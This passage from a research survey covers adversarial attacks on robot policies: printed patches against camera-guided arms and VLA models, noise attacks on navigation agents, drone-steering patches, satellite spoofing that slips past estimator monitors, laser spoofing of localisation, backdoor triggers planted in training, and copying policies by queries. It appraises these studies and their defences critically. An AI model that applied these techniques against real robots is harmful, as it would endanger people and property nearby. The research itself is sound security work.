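| Toilet | 81.25% | 75% | 56.25% |
| Average | 94.85% | 84.44% | 72.46% |

The average reduction of 22.39% that Chen and colleagues report is in percentage points. The average fell from 94.85% to 72.46%, a relative reduction of 23.6%. The samples also seem to have been small. The 100 test episodes were probably divided among the six objects, because a rate of 93.75% matches 15 successes in 16 attempts but no whole number of successes in 100.

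Although the patch hid the television in 98% of views, the robot still found it in 60% of episodes. This may be partly because a moving robot gets many chances to detect the television. If each view independently had a 1.65% chance of a correct detection, 50 views would produce at least one with a probability of 56%, though real views are not independent. Habitat also doesn't support transparent materials, so the patch looked different there from the one the attack had optimised, which may also explain part of the gap.

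Chen and colleagues did not test the attack on a real robot. They suggest printing the patch on transparent film, but they have not tested whether it still works when printed, in changing light and through a real camera. An outside attacker would also need the detector's weights, which are easy to get if the robot uses a published network without retraining it.

### Finding harmful noise by trial and error

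*AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) attacks navigation systems without using their weights. These systems follow written directions through a simulated building. HAMT is a Transformer trained for this task, whereas MapGPT gives the images and directions to a general-purpose model, either Qwen3-VL or GPT-4V in these tests. At each step, the system moves to one of the neighbouring viewpoints or stops. As in Atari, a small change can therefore make the system switch from one action to another.

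The attack adds the same noise pattern to every image in a run. The pattern is smooth and cloudy, like haze or dust on a lens. A search for the most harmful pattern needs a measure of progress, and failure alone is a poor one, because most early attempts change nothing. *AdvNav* therefore combines three signals:

- **Route score.** This rises when the robot stops further from the goal or takes a less efficient route.
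- **Step score.** At each step, the attacker subtracts the probability of the correct move from that of the likeliest wrong move, then adds up the differences.
- **Deviation flag.** This records whether the robot left the correct route.

Suppose the system gives the correct move a probability of 0.7 and the most likely wrong move 0.2, so the step scores −0.5. Under a new noise pattern, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, and the score rises to −0.1. The robot still makes the correct move, but the attacker learns that the pattern is worth developing.

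In each round, the attack tests ten candidate patterns by adding each one separately to the best noise found so far and running the whole task. It ranks candidates that pushed the robot off its route first, then those that raised the step score, and builds the next ten from the best. If no candidate helps, the next round subtracts patterns instead of adding them.

The table gives the share of previously successful tasks that failed under attack. Li and Jiang tuned the three simpler disturbances as well.

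| Victim | Brightness | Black mask | Random-looking noise | AdvNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMT | 7.67% | 38.74% | 19.10% | 49.70% |
| MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | 48.60% | 17.78% | 58.76% | 65.96% |
| MapGPT with GPT-4V | 55.26% | 27.40% | 76.92% | 87.30% |

Ordinary noise, once tuned, came within about ten percentage points of the new method against MapGPT, so much of the damage did not require that method. The comparison also does not measure chance failures. It counts only tasks that MapGPT had completed once, so the failure rate without an attack is zero by definition. If MapGPT's answers vary from run to run, some of these tasks would have failed on a second try even without an attack, and an attack that makes many tries is likely to hit such a failure.

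Li and Jiang call the attack black-box, but the attacker has to alter the images inside the program, read the probability of every move, know the correct route, and repeat the same task from the start up to 200 times. Attacking HAMT took about seven rounds on average, or roughly 70 runs per task.

The attack's success depends most on the probabilities. In a smaller test on HAMT, the full attack succeeded in 47.87% of tasks. Without the step score, which depends on the probabilities, it succeeded in 30.85%, and a random search without feedback succeeded in 23.40%. An attacker who could measure only where the robot went would therefore gain little over random search. All the tests took place in a simulator, and nobody has shown that real haze or dirt on a lens could reproduce the patterns.

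### Attacks on drones

A patch on a wall works only while it is in view of the victim's camera. In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) proposed mounting the patch on a second drone, which can keep it in view. They tested the idea on a published network and its images. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) added real flights in a follow-up, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*.

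The victim was a small drone that follows a person. Its network, PULP-Frontnet, estimates the person's position from a camera image of 160 by 96 pixels, and a conventional controller then moves the drone to keep the person in the centre of the view. The attack uses the network's weights to design patches that produce a false position chosen by the attacker. A patch's location in the image also affects the estimate, so the attack optimises the patches and their placement together. The attacking drone can in principle steer the victim by changing which patch it shows to the victim's camera and from where.

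In the flight tests, the attacker tried to make the victim follow a curve that stayed within half a metre of a centre line. The victim's average distance from this curve was:

- 0.57 metres when it followed a person and there was no attacker;
- 0.47 metres with only the attacker present;
- 0.34 metres with both present.

The patch distracted the drone from the person, but by these numbers the attacker had only loose control over it. The attacker alone reduced the distance by 0.10 metres, less than half the variation within a flight. The lowest figure is misleading. Hanfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the person drew the victim's attention back during the second half of that flight and happened to lead it closer to the curve. Air resistance on the patch also kept the attacking drone slow.

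Other researchers have attacked policies that directly choose the robot's movements. An early example, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), found that perturbing the observations of a simulated wheeled robot among pedestrians sharply increased collisions. A policy that allowed for a certain amount of observation error when choosing each action collided less often. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its attack as the first on a drone controlled by reinforcement learning and proposes networks to detect it.

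Two papers consider how an outsider might attack a drone that avoids other aircraft. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) uses a gradient attack, which needs a copy of the drone's policy. It suggests that an attacker could build this copy by imitation, using the positions and speeds that aircraft broadcast without encryption. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), a false position signal makes nearby obstacles seem further away than they are.

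Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, follows such a signal through the whole system. The simulated drone has a conventional state estimator, a learned policy that chooses its velocity, and a conventional flight controller. The estimator predicts the drone's position from its accelerations and corrects the prediction whenever a satellite reading arrives:

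new estimate = prediction + K × (satellite reading − prediction)

The gain K sets how much weight the reading gets. A monitor compares the difference in brackets with its expected size and flags the reading if the difference is too large.

A simplified example shows how a false signal can get past this check. Suppose K is 0.2, the drone's motion sensors are accurate, and an attacker shifts every satellite reading by 1 metre. The first reading differs from the prediction by 1 metre and moves the estimate by 0.2 metres. With each further reading, the estimate's error grows and the difference that the monitor can detect shrinks. After ten readings, the estimate is wrong by 0.89 metres, but the next reading differs from the prediction by only 0.11 metres.

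In Panda's simulation, the policy receives the position of the nearest obstacle relative to the drone's estimated position. A 1-metre error in the estimate therefore makes the obstacle appear about 1 metre from where it really is, and the drone may steer into it. A drone that measured the distance to obstacles with its own sensors would not make this mistake.

Panda searched for false signals that reduced the policy's return while causing few flagged readings. The best ones cut mission success from about 98% to between 28% and 29%, and raised the typical collision rate from 2% to about 71%. A simple shift reduced success to 45%. Four detectors that examined the satellite discrepancies did hardly better than guessing against the optimised signals, although they recognised cruder, wave-shaped ones almost perfectly. Two others that looked for unusual flight paths raised an alarm in only 10%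 to 15% of the attacked flights.

The monitor fails here because it checks whether a reading is plausible, not whether the policy will react badly to it. However, an attacker needs considerable access to exploit this, because they have to run the victim's policy many times in simulation and then continuously adjust the false signal as the real drone moves.

Of these drone studies, only the one by Hanfeld and colleagues reports attacks on real drones in flight. The patches in that study fooled a network that estimated a person's position but did not choose the drone's movements.

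### Laser attacks on localisation

Policies that avoid obstacles with a laser scanner have had less attention from attackers. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) simulates an attack on the laser by adding random noise of up to 5 metres to its readings. As with the random pushes on walking robots, withstanding this noise doesn't show that a policy would withstand errors chosen to mislead it.

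Hardware experiments with lasers have instead targeted localisation. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used a laser beside the route to corrupt the scans of a passing ground vehicle. They attacked scan matching, which works out how a vehicle has moved by aligning its latest scan with an earlier scan or a map. Scan matching is a conventional algorithm, not a learned policy.

Scan matching depends on the shape of the surroundings. In a long corridor, the side walls fix the robot's position from left to right, but only the end wall shows how far along it is. The calculation can be written as a matrix, to which every scanned point adds n nᵀ, where n is the direction perpendicular to the surface at that point. With 100 points on the side walls and 10 on the end wall, the matrix is

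H = [10, 0; 0, 100]

The smaller number, 10, is for the direction along the corridor, where the robot's position is less certain. If the ten points on the end wall disappear, this number falls to 0, and every position along the corridor fits the scan equally well. Nagata and colleagues used this idea to score how vulnerable each place on a route is. An operator can use the score to find places where a robot should not rely on its laser alone.

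The table shows the error in the vehicle's estimated position for three widely used algorithms.

| Algorithm | Attack removes points | Attack adds false points |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The main result, errors above 4.2 metres for all three algorithms, therefore holds only when the attack removes points. Adding false points did more damage in simulation, but the real equipment could falsify only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 scan lines. Nagata and colleagues also limited the sensor's range to 50 metres to make some parts of the course more vulnerable than others, and the vehicle had no other sensor to correct its position.

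These figures measure errors in the software's estimate of the vehicle's position, not how far the vehicle steered off course. The errors would still mislead a learned policy that relies on the estimate. If the goal is 10 metres straight ahead and the estimated position is 4.2 metres too far to one side, the direction to the goal is wrong by about 23°, and even a perfectly robust policy would head the wrong way. The experiment does not show how a policy that receives the laser readings directly would respond to the same interference. It might ignore missing points that confuse scan matching, or turn into a gap that does not exist.

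Nagata and colleagues suggested that adding an inertial sensor might help. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) then tested a new attack on systems that have one. The attack adds a false wall, shaped and moved so that the matching errors all point the same way instead of cancelling out. It works even in places with many distinct features, where the earlier attack often failed. In simulation it caused errors of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials on average, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall.

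The real-world test took place indoors with a sensor unit built to resemble a mobile robot. The attack succeeded almost every time against three algorithms, two of which combine laser and inertial data. However, the 100 trials for each recording were runs of the software with different random settings, not separate laser attacks.

The proposed defence estimates the robot's movement separately from laser scans and from inertial sensors, which a laser cannot affect, instead of blending the data into one estimate. If the two estimates differ too much in direction and speed, the system discards the laser-based position, uses the inertial one, and restarts scan matching after the attack. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct, and it detected 97% of the errors that the attack caused.

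Those figures come from the simulated attack, not the indoor recordings. Inertial estimates also drift, so the fallback works only for short interruptions. An attacker who built up the error slowly enough might stay below the alarm threshold, as the false satellite signals did in Panda's simulation. Nagata and colleagues did not test their defence against this.

### Triggers planted during training

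Patches, noise and false signals exploit weaknesses that a system already has, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that an attacker trains into a policy. The policy behaves normally until a trigger appears, then carries out an action that the attacker chose.

In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot often used in research. Its policy receives an 84-by-84-pixel camera image and 36 laser distance readings, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. The trigger, a printed patch on the floor, can change the image but not the laser readings, which differ every time the robot approaches it.

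The attacker starts with a policy that has learned to navigate in simulation, then continues its training as follows:

1. Collect a batch of normal driving and train on it as usual.
2. Select the 5% of steps at which the outcome differed most from what the critic expected, since these affect learning most.
3. Paste a patch into the lower part of those images, and train the policy to respond with the chosen action: stop, drive straight, turn left or turn right.
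4. Update a diffusion model that generates the patches, so that the policy learns to react to a family of similar patterns instead of a single one.

The patches vary in size, brightness and angle to prepare the policy for a real camera. The attacker then prints one and puts it on the robot's route.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones, TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets, developed mainly on Atari and other simulated tasks. All the methods used the same share of altered steps and variation in size and brightness. The table gives results on the real robot for policies trained with PPO and TRPO.

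| Method | PPO: reached the goal without the trigger | PPO: trigger worked | TRPO: reached the goal without the trigger | TRPO: trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| New method | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

The methods from games carried over poorly, with success rates between 11.9% and 57.0%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the changing laser readings, because a policy that has learned to link one fixed pattern with an action may not react to that pattern when the rest of its observation changes. Their results support using varied patches, since the new method's success on the PPO policy fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single fixed patch. But varied patches could also help with changes in the camera image,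 and no test used a robot without a laser scanner, so the cause remains uncertain.

The attacker needs more control than the paper suggests. The paper describes someone who can only alter a small part of the training data, but in step 3 the attacker also trains the policy directly towards the chosen action. That level of access fits a dishonest supplier or someone who has taken over the training computer better than someone who adds a few altered images to a dataset.

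The 83.5% success rate applies only to a policy trained with the backdoor, because the printed patch has no planted response to activate in a policy trained without it. The figure therefore does not measure how easily a stranger could mislead an ordinary TurtleBot3. The attack endangers people who use a policy that someone else trained. Normal driving tests would give them little sign of the backdoor, since the PPO policy with the backdoor reached its goal in 89.1% of runs and the clean one in 91.1%.

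## Printed patches against camera-guided robot arms

The patch on the TurtleBot's route worked because an attacker had trained the policy to react to it. Other researchers design patches for policies that nobody has tampered with. These patches target VLA models, mostly ones that move a robot arm with a gripper.

### From an image and an instruction to a movement

Most of these attacks use OpenVLA, a publicly released model, either as the victim or as a point of comparison. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, divide its operation into four stages:

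1. Image networks turn the camera picture into a grid of vectors, called visual tokens, each describing a small region.
2. A projector converts these tokens into the format that a language model uses for words.
3. The language model processes the visual tokens together with the instruction. A mechanism called attention sets how much each word draws on each part of the picture.
4. An action head turns the result into a command for the arm.

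The command has seven parts: three changes in the hand's position, three changes in its rotation, and whether the gripper is open or closed. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and picks one bin for each, much as a language model picks its next word. These choices are called discrete action tokens.

The attacker therefore has a list of actions to work with again, as in Atari, but making the model choose a different action is no longer enough. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007. A patch that shifts the model's choice by one bin hardly changes the movement, so the attacker has to shift it by many bins.

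Other VLA models, such as π0 and its successor π0.5, output real numbers by flow matching. They produce a whole action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, by starting with random numbers and refining them. In training, the network receives mixtures of a correct chunk A and random noise n:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)n, with τ between 0 and 1

The network learns to output the velocity A − n, which points from the noise to the correct chunk. At run time, π0 starts from noise and takes ten steps. Each step adds a tenth of the velocity that the network predicts from the current numbers and the observation.

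Suppose a chunk contains a single command whose correct value is 0.3, and the noise starts at −0.5. The correct velocity is 0.8, so each of the ten steps adds 0.08 and the command ends at 0.3. If a patch changes the predicted velocity to −0.2 at every step, the command ends at −0.7. The attacker can optimise the patch to change either the velocity or the final command, though the latter requires calculating gradients through all ten steps.

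Executing actions in chunks also delays correction. In the *DRIFT* tests (Tae and Lee, 2026), the robot carried out five commands before the policy received another image.

In 2024, Diffusion Policy Attacker showed that diffusion policies, an older related type that includes the navigation policy NoMaD, are also vulnerable. According to Tae and Lee, its perturbations target the objective that trains these policies to remove noise.

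### Designing a patch that moves the arm

The attacker looks for one patch δ that works in many scenes and positions:

maximise the average over x and T of D(π(x with T(δ)), π(x))

Here x is a camera image with its instruction, T places the patch and may rotate or distort it, and D measures how far the action moves from the clean one. The patch is a universal perturbation limited in area rather than in pixel change, so it may change its pixels completely but covers only a small part of the image. The Atari attacks that concentrated their changes in a few pixels similarly made larger changes to a smaller area.

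Wang and colleagues (2024) compared several choices of D. A standard attack only lowers the probability of the correct bin. Their action-discrepancy attack pulls the probability-weighted average of the bin values towards whichever end of the range is further from the correct action.

Suppose there are five bins, at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the correct one is 0.5. One patch makes the model certain of 0, and another makes it certain of −1. The standard attack scores them equally because both remove all probability from the correct bin. The new attack minimizes the squared distance between the model's output and −1, which is 2.25 without a patch, 1 with the first patch and 0 with the second, so it selects the second.

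Another objective turns the hand's movement away from its correct direction, and a further one forces an output to a chosen value. Forcing an output to zero, for example, stops the hand moving along the axis that output controls.

The simulated tests used the four LIBERO task groups, with 500 runs in each. OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch and in 28.3% with a patch of random noise. It failed in every run when the action-discrepancy patch targeted the three position outputs. The standard attack already caused failure in 99.5% of runs, so the new objective added almost nothing in these tests.

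In a harder test, the researchers optimised the patches on recordings of real robots, using the general version of OpenVLA, and then tried them in the simulator on versions trained for LIBERO. The action-discrepancy patch still made every run fail, while the equivalent standard patch made about 79% fail. The paper calls this the "physical" setting, as Lu and colleagues do for their own patches, but only the images used to optimise the patches came from real robots.

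The real-world test used a UR10e arm and a fixed webcam. Over 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, the attack succeeded in just over 43%. The paper's main text gives no failure rate for the same tasks without the patch. OpenVLA failed in almost a quarter of the simulated runs without an attack, so some of the 43% may be ordinary failures.

Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. The researchers suspect that OpenVLA learned from too few robots and camera positions, and so relies on the arm's appearance. If so, resembling a joint would make a patch more effective against OpenVLA but could make it less effective against other models.

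### Attackers who know less about the victim

An attacker without the victim's weights needs a surrogate, which could be a copy extracted from the victim or a related public model. Lu and colleagues used a public model, OpenVLA. They attacked the visual tokens rather than the actions, because different models might represent a scene similarly even if they compute actions differently. They found that a linear map from the surrogate's visual features explained about 65% of the variation in a victim's features.

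This gives a lower limit on the damage to the victim's view of the scene:

shift in the victim's features ≥ σ × (shift in the surrogate's features) − e

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the linear map stretches any direction, and e bounds the part of the change that the map does not capture. If σ is 0.5, e is 2 and the patch shifts the surrogate's features by 10, the victim's features must shift by at least 3. This lower bound is useful only if σ is not too small, and it does not establish that the action will change.

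The attack combines this feature shift with three additions. It hardens the surrogate with invisible noise that weakens the patch during training, draws the model's attention to the patch, and makes the patch resemble words such as "put" and "left". These additions may matter little. OpenVLA-oft, a faster and more accurate descendant of OpenVLA, still completed 61.5% of its tasks under the full attack. Removing any one addition raised this to between 62.25% and 63.5%, which could easily be chance in 400 runs. Removing the feature shift raised it to 85.75%.

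The best transfer result was against OpenVLA-oft-w, a version of the same descendant trained on all four task groups. Its success rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75%, but only to 40.25% with a patch optimised on real recordings. Against π0, which has a different architecture and training data, the two patches reduced success from 92% to 86% and 83.5%. Lu and colleagues also tried a patch on a real robot, three times on each of three tasks. Every attempt failed, but nine runs are too few to estimate a rate.

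A second restriction concerns how much of the robot's activity the attacker sees. The attacks above optimise on complete runs or large collections of recordings. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, a different group from the 2024 study, allowed only the first few frames of a run. Their attack works in two stages:

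1. Find the region of the last available frame that receives the most attention from the words of the instruction, and put the patch there.
2. Optimise the patch to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction, and to push the hand in the direction that would bend its path most sharply.

OpenVLA failed in 81% of simulated runs with 30 frames and in 59% with 10. These rates include runs that would have failed without the attack. The attack did about as well against Hume, another VLA model, which failed in 84% of runs.

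The attacker still needs the victim's attention maps and gradients, which in practice means having a copy of its network. Computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre processor, before any printing, so an attacker would probably have to watch one run and use the patch on a later one.

This study has the clearest measurements on a real robot. The researchers printed an 18-centimetre square patch, mounted it facing an overhead camera and ran OpenVLA on an industrial arm. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. Success in putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success in moving a toy tiger between bowls fell from 58% to 8%. Someone who can place a suitable patch in the camera's view can evidently stop such a robot from doing its job.

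The test did not include a printed sheet with a meaningless pattern, so it does not show how much of the drop came from the pattern's design. In simulations reported in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), patches of random noise were enough to cut OpenVLA's success rate from 68.75% to 48.98%. The patches covered 5% of the image and were placed at random positions, where they could hide something important.

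Pang and colleagues asked whether an attacker could succeed without access to any VLA model. Developers usually build a VLA model by training a public vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to control robots. The attack optimises its patch using only the public model. One part of the attack scrambles the visual tokens so that the description of each region no longer matches its position in the image. The other part compares the model's internal description of the image with its word vectors, and reduces the similarity to the words for the object, property or spatial relation that matters for the task.

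A patch that combined both parts, optimised on LIBERO images, lowered OpenVLA's success rate to 33.2%. Noise alone accounts for 20 of the roughly 36 percentage points lost, and the design for the other 16. The success rate of UniVLA, which has the same ancestor, fell from 93.08% to 45.95% with the patch and to 67.55% with noise.

The attacker has to identify which model the victim was built from. OpenVLA's success rate was 43.78% under a patch designed on a model with the same language network but different image networks, and 48.73% under one designed on a more distant model, which was no more effective than noise. Images from the victim's own tasks mattered less, since patches optimised on real-world recordings did about as much damage in the simulator as patches optimised on LIBERO.

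In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) then used a single patch against several policies. Their surrogate, FastWAM, is a world action model, which chooses actions and also learns to predict how the scene will change. The patch changes the network's internal values just before the network converts them into actions. This targets a later stage than the visual tokens, but the attacker doesn't have to choose a particular wrong movement.

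Liu and colleagues also made the simulated patch behave more like a physical object. They put a flat 25-centimetre square under one of the objects in the task. It appeared in perspective in both camera views, and the arm and other objects could cover it. Many of the other simulated tests pasted the patch over the camera image, so nothing could hide it.

The same patch worked against four policies that were not used to design it. It lowered π0's success rate the most, from 93% to 24.25%. With an unoptimised patch in the same place, π0 succeeded in 76.25% of runs. Position mattered as much as the pattern. When the optimised patch was moved elsewhere on the table, π0 succeeded in 50% to 77% of runs.

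By moving the patch, the attacker could also choose which object the robot would mishandle, though not how the arm would move. In six tasks with two movable objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch from under the first object to under the second, without changing its pattern. Across five policies, the robots then completed only 2% to 3% of tasks. In 87% to 90% of the failures, they had handled the first object correctly.

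The table compares the five studies. Percentages are average task success rates in LIBERO. An unoptimised patch is random noise of the same size.

| Study | What the attacker uses | Victim | No patch | Unoptimised patch | Optimised patch | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | The victim's weights | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 71.7% | 0% | Attack succeeded in over 43% of 100 trials |
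| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA's weights | OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.3% | – | 5.8% | All attacked runs failed (three tasks, three runs each) |
| | | π0 | 92.0% | – | 86.0% | |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | 30 frames and the victim's gradients | OpenVLA | – | – | 19.0% | Success fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% |
| | | Hume | – | – | 15.8% | |
| Pang and colleagues | The ancestor's weights | OpenVLA | 68.8% | 49.0% | 33.2% | Not tested |
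| | | UniVLA | 93.1% | 67.6% | 46.0% | |
| | | π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% | |
| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM's weights | LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | Printed patches disrupted tasks; the main paper gives no rates |
| | | Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% | |
| | | OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% | |
| | | π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% | |

The rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the patches differ in size, position and camera view. There is much less evidence from physical tests than from simulation. Only the two studies by the Wang groups ran enough trials on real robots to give a useful rate, and both attacks used the victim's own network.

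### Do flow-matching policies resist patches?

π0 lost only 6 to 8.5 percentage points in the tests by Lu and colleagues, and π0.5 lost hardly more under the ancestor attack than under random noise. An earlier benchmark, which Tae and Lee cite, had also found π0 more robust than models that output discrete tokens. Pang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Robot training may have changed π0.5 so much that its ancestor is a poor surrogate, and the repeated refinement of the action may smooth out errors.

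Tae and Lee tested whether the refinement itself gives protection. Their attack, DRIFT, has white-box access and changes the velocity that the network predicts in the first of the ten steps:

maximise the average over images of ‖v(n, image with patch) − v(n, clean image)‖²

Both predictions start from noise n, so the attacker needs only one refinement step to compute the gradient. The patch goes on the gripper, in view of the robot's wrist camera. The researchers optimised it on 696 images from one LIBERO group and then used it unchanged on all four groups.

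The table shows the share of normally successful tasks that each patch caused to fail. The action attack targets the final chunk, and the feature attack targets the image network.

| Victim | Random patch | Action attack | Feature attack | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 3.7% | 13.2% | 25.3% | 99.8% |
| π0.5 | 6.5% | 30.5% | 1.5% | 99.3% |

The patch covered about 2% of the wrist image for π0 and 8% for π0.5. The feature attack used the larger size on both.

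These results show that flow matching does not protect a policy against an attacker who has its weights. Older attacks failed at least partly because they were hard to optimise. The results of the action attack on π0.5, for example, varied so much across its three runs that one run probably caused most of the tasks to fail and the other two very few. Patches that exploit the final action evidently exist, but the optimisation does not reliably find them.

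Under DRIFT, the robot closed its gripper within the first seven control steps in all five runs the researchers examined, before it had reached anything. Without the patch, it closed the gripper at around step 46. The arm kept moving, but its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres. In one task involving a bowl, 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the wrist image normally fell on the area where the patch would go. With the patch there, this rose to around 30%.

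Optimising against more steps weakened the attack, contrary to what Tae and Lee expected. Targeting only the first step made 99.8% of tasks fail, while targeting the first three or five made under 80% fail. This is probably because a pixel change that helps the attack on one step can hurt it on another. Suppose brightening a pixel helps the attack on the first step by 0.5 but hurts it on a later step by 0.8. The sum is −0.3, so the optimiser darkens the pixel, which weakens the attack on the first step.

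A further test supports this explanation. When Tae and Lee removed the conflicting parts of the gradients before adding them up, the success rate of an attack on the first five steps rose from 77% to 100%. The patch stays in view for all ten steps, even when the calculation that designs it stops after the first.

The attack also has a sharp threshold. When each pixel of the patch could change by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack made at most 8.2% of tasks fail. At 0.1, it made 97% fail, so a test that stopped at 0.05 would have made π0 appear robust.

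DRIFT also helps explain why π0.5 resisted the ancestor attack. The same type of model failed almost completely when the attacker had its weights, so refinement cannot generally smooth out the effects of a patch. A poor surrogate is a better explanation, since DRIFT patches also transferred badly between π0 and π0.5. A patch designed for π0 caused failures in 8.9% of π0.5's tasks, and one designed for π0.5 caused failures in 24.7% of π0's.

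Tae and Lee conclude that each patch is specific to its model, but later results from FastWAM weaken that conclusion for π0. When Liu and colleagues adapted DRIFT to FastWAM and put the patch under the target object, π0's success rate fell to 34.75%. They did not test π0.5, so π0.5 may still be harder to attack without access to its weights. The method by Lu and colleagues was also more effective in these tests, reducing π0's success rate to 49% rather than 86%. Both the surrogate and the patch's position had changed, so it is unclear which mattered more.

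DRIFT has not been tested physically. Its patch corresponds to a sticker 2 to 3 centimetres wide, but the researchers pasted it into simulated images at a fixed position. An attacker would need physical access to the robot to put the sticker on its gripper.

### Cleaning the image and checking the robot

The simplest defence is to process the camera image before the policy receives it. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail that a patch may depend on. Results differ greatly between attacks. Against the 30-frame attack, compression at quality 60 reduced OpenVLA's average failure rate only from 81% to 79.2%, and blurring reduced it to 80.2%, even though the attackers had not adapted their patches to either defence. The patches in the 2024 study got past most of the four existing defences it tested.

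Compression worked much better against DRIFT. At quality settings of about 50 to 60 and below, the patch made at most 12% of tasks fail in three of the four LIBERO groups. In the fourth, which has the longest tasks, it still made 16% to 21% fail at the strongest compression. Compression did not stop an attacker who prepared for it. When Tae and Lee included compression in the attacker's optimisation, the attack's success rate at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%.

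Printing and photographing a patch remove fine detail, as compression does. DRIFT is sensitive to compression, so there is reason to doubt that the same patch would work as a sticker, although a patch designed to survive compression might also survive printing.

Another approach is to check the image against something the patch cannot change. The 2024 study suggests using the arm's physical structure to estimate where its joints are, and rejecting images that imply an impossible position. This would address patches that imitate parts of the robot, but it might not help against a patch that hides or disguises the object to be grasped. Pang and colleagues describe a later attack, VLA-Hijack, that exploits how VLA models locate their own arm in the image, so this weakness in locating the arm seems to extend beyond the first patches.

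Pang and colleagues propose two checks on the scene. One monitors the visual tokens for unusual changes, and the other uses an independent detector to check whether the object named in the instruction is where the policy's attention is. They also suggest that developers collect patches designed on each public ancestor and use them to test and train all its descendants. Limiting or monitoring queries would not help, because this attacker never queries the victim.

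None of the studies described here tested these proposals, so it is unknown how they would fare against an attacker who adapts. For example, the gripper closes early under DRIFT, and a simple program that refused to close it when nothing is near would catch the patch that Tae and Lee designed. But an attacker who knew about the rule could add a penalty for closing early and look for a patch that makes the arm miss with its gripper open.

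## Copying a controller by sending it queries

An attacker without a policy's weights can design a patch on a related public model, but the results for π0.5 show how poorly that can work. A copy of the victim policy would be a better surrogate.

### Copying as imitation learning

The simplest way to copy a controller is behavioural cloning, with the victim as the expert. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) tried a more elaborate method on CartPole, a toy task where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. They recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of play, including the rewards, by policies trained with DQN, A2C and PPO.

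Their copies learned an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action. Besides the usual reinforcement-learning loss, training included a penalty unless the victim's action a* beat every other action by a margin of 0.8:

penalty = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

Here m(a) is 0 for the victim's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the victim went left, and the copy rates left at 1.0 and right at 0.5. The penalty is (0.5 + 0.8) − 1.0 = 0.3, so training keeps widening the gap even though the copy already prefers left.

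The copies then trained for 100,000 steps in the attacker's own version of the task. That was not enough to master it, but they were already useful as surrogates. The table shows the number of steps, out of 500 in an episode, at which a fast gradient sign perturbation computed on the copy also changed the victim's action.

| Victim | 1,000 recorded steps | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3 | 78 | 175 |
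| A2C | 22 | 151 | 156 |
| PPO | 75 | 113 | 174 |

Surrogates trained on more recordings were better, but attacks made with even the best ones changed the victim's action at only about a third of the steps. That may be enough for an attacker who chooses when to interfere. In another test, an adversary used the surrogates to time its interventions, and about six to eleven per episode removed almost the entire return. That test assumed that every intervention forced the intended action.

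### Identifying the training algorithm first

*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two goals. Accuracy extraction aims for a copy that earns as much reward as the victim, which is enough for a thief who only wants a working controller. In fidelity extraction, the copy should also take the same actions as the victim, including its mistakes, which matters more to someone who wants a surrogate.

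They proved that a good enough imitation method achieves both, provided that the copy can represent the same policies as the victim. They took this to mean that the attacker should use the victim's training algorithm. Their attacker can run the victim in its normal environment and record states and actions, but doesn't know the algorithm, so the attack starts by identifying it:

1. Train 50 policies with each of five algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR) and record 50 action sequences from each policy.
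2. Train a classifier to name the algorithm from a sequence of 200 actions.
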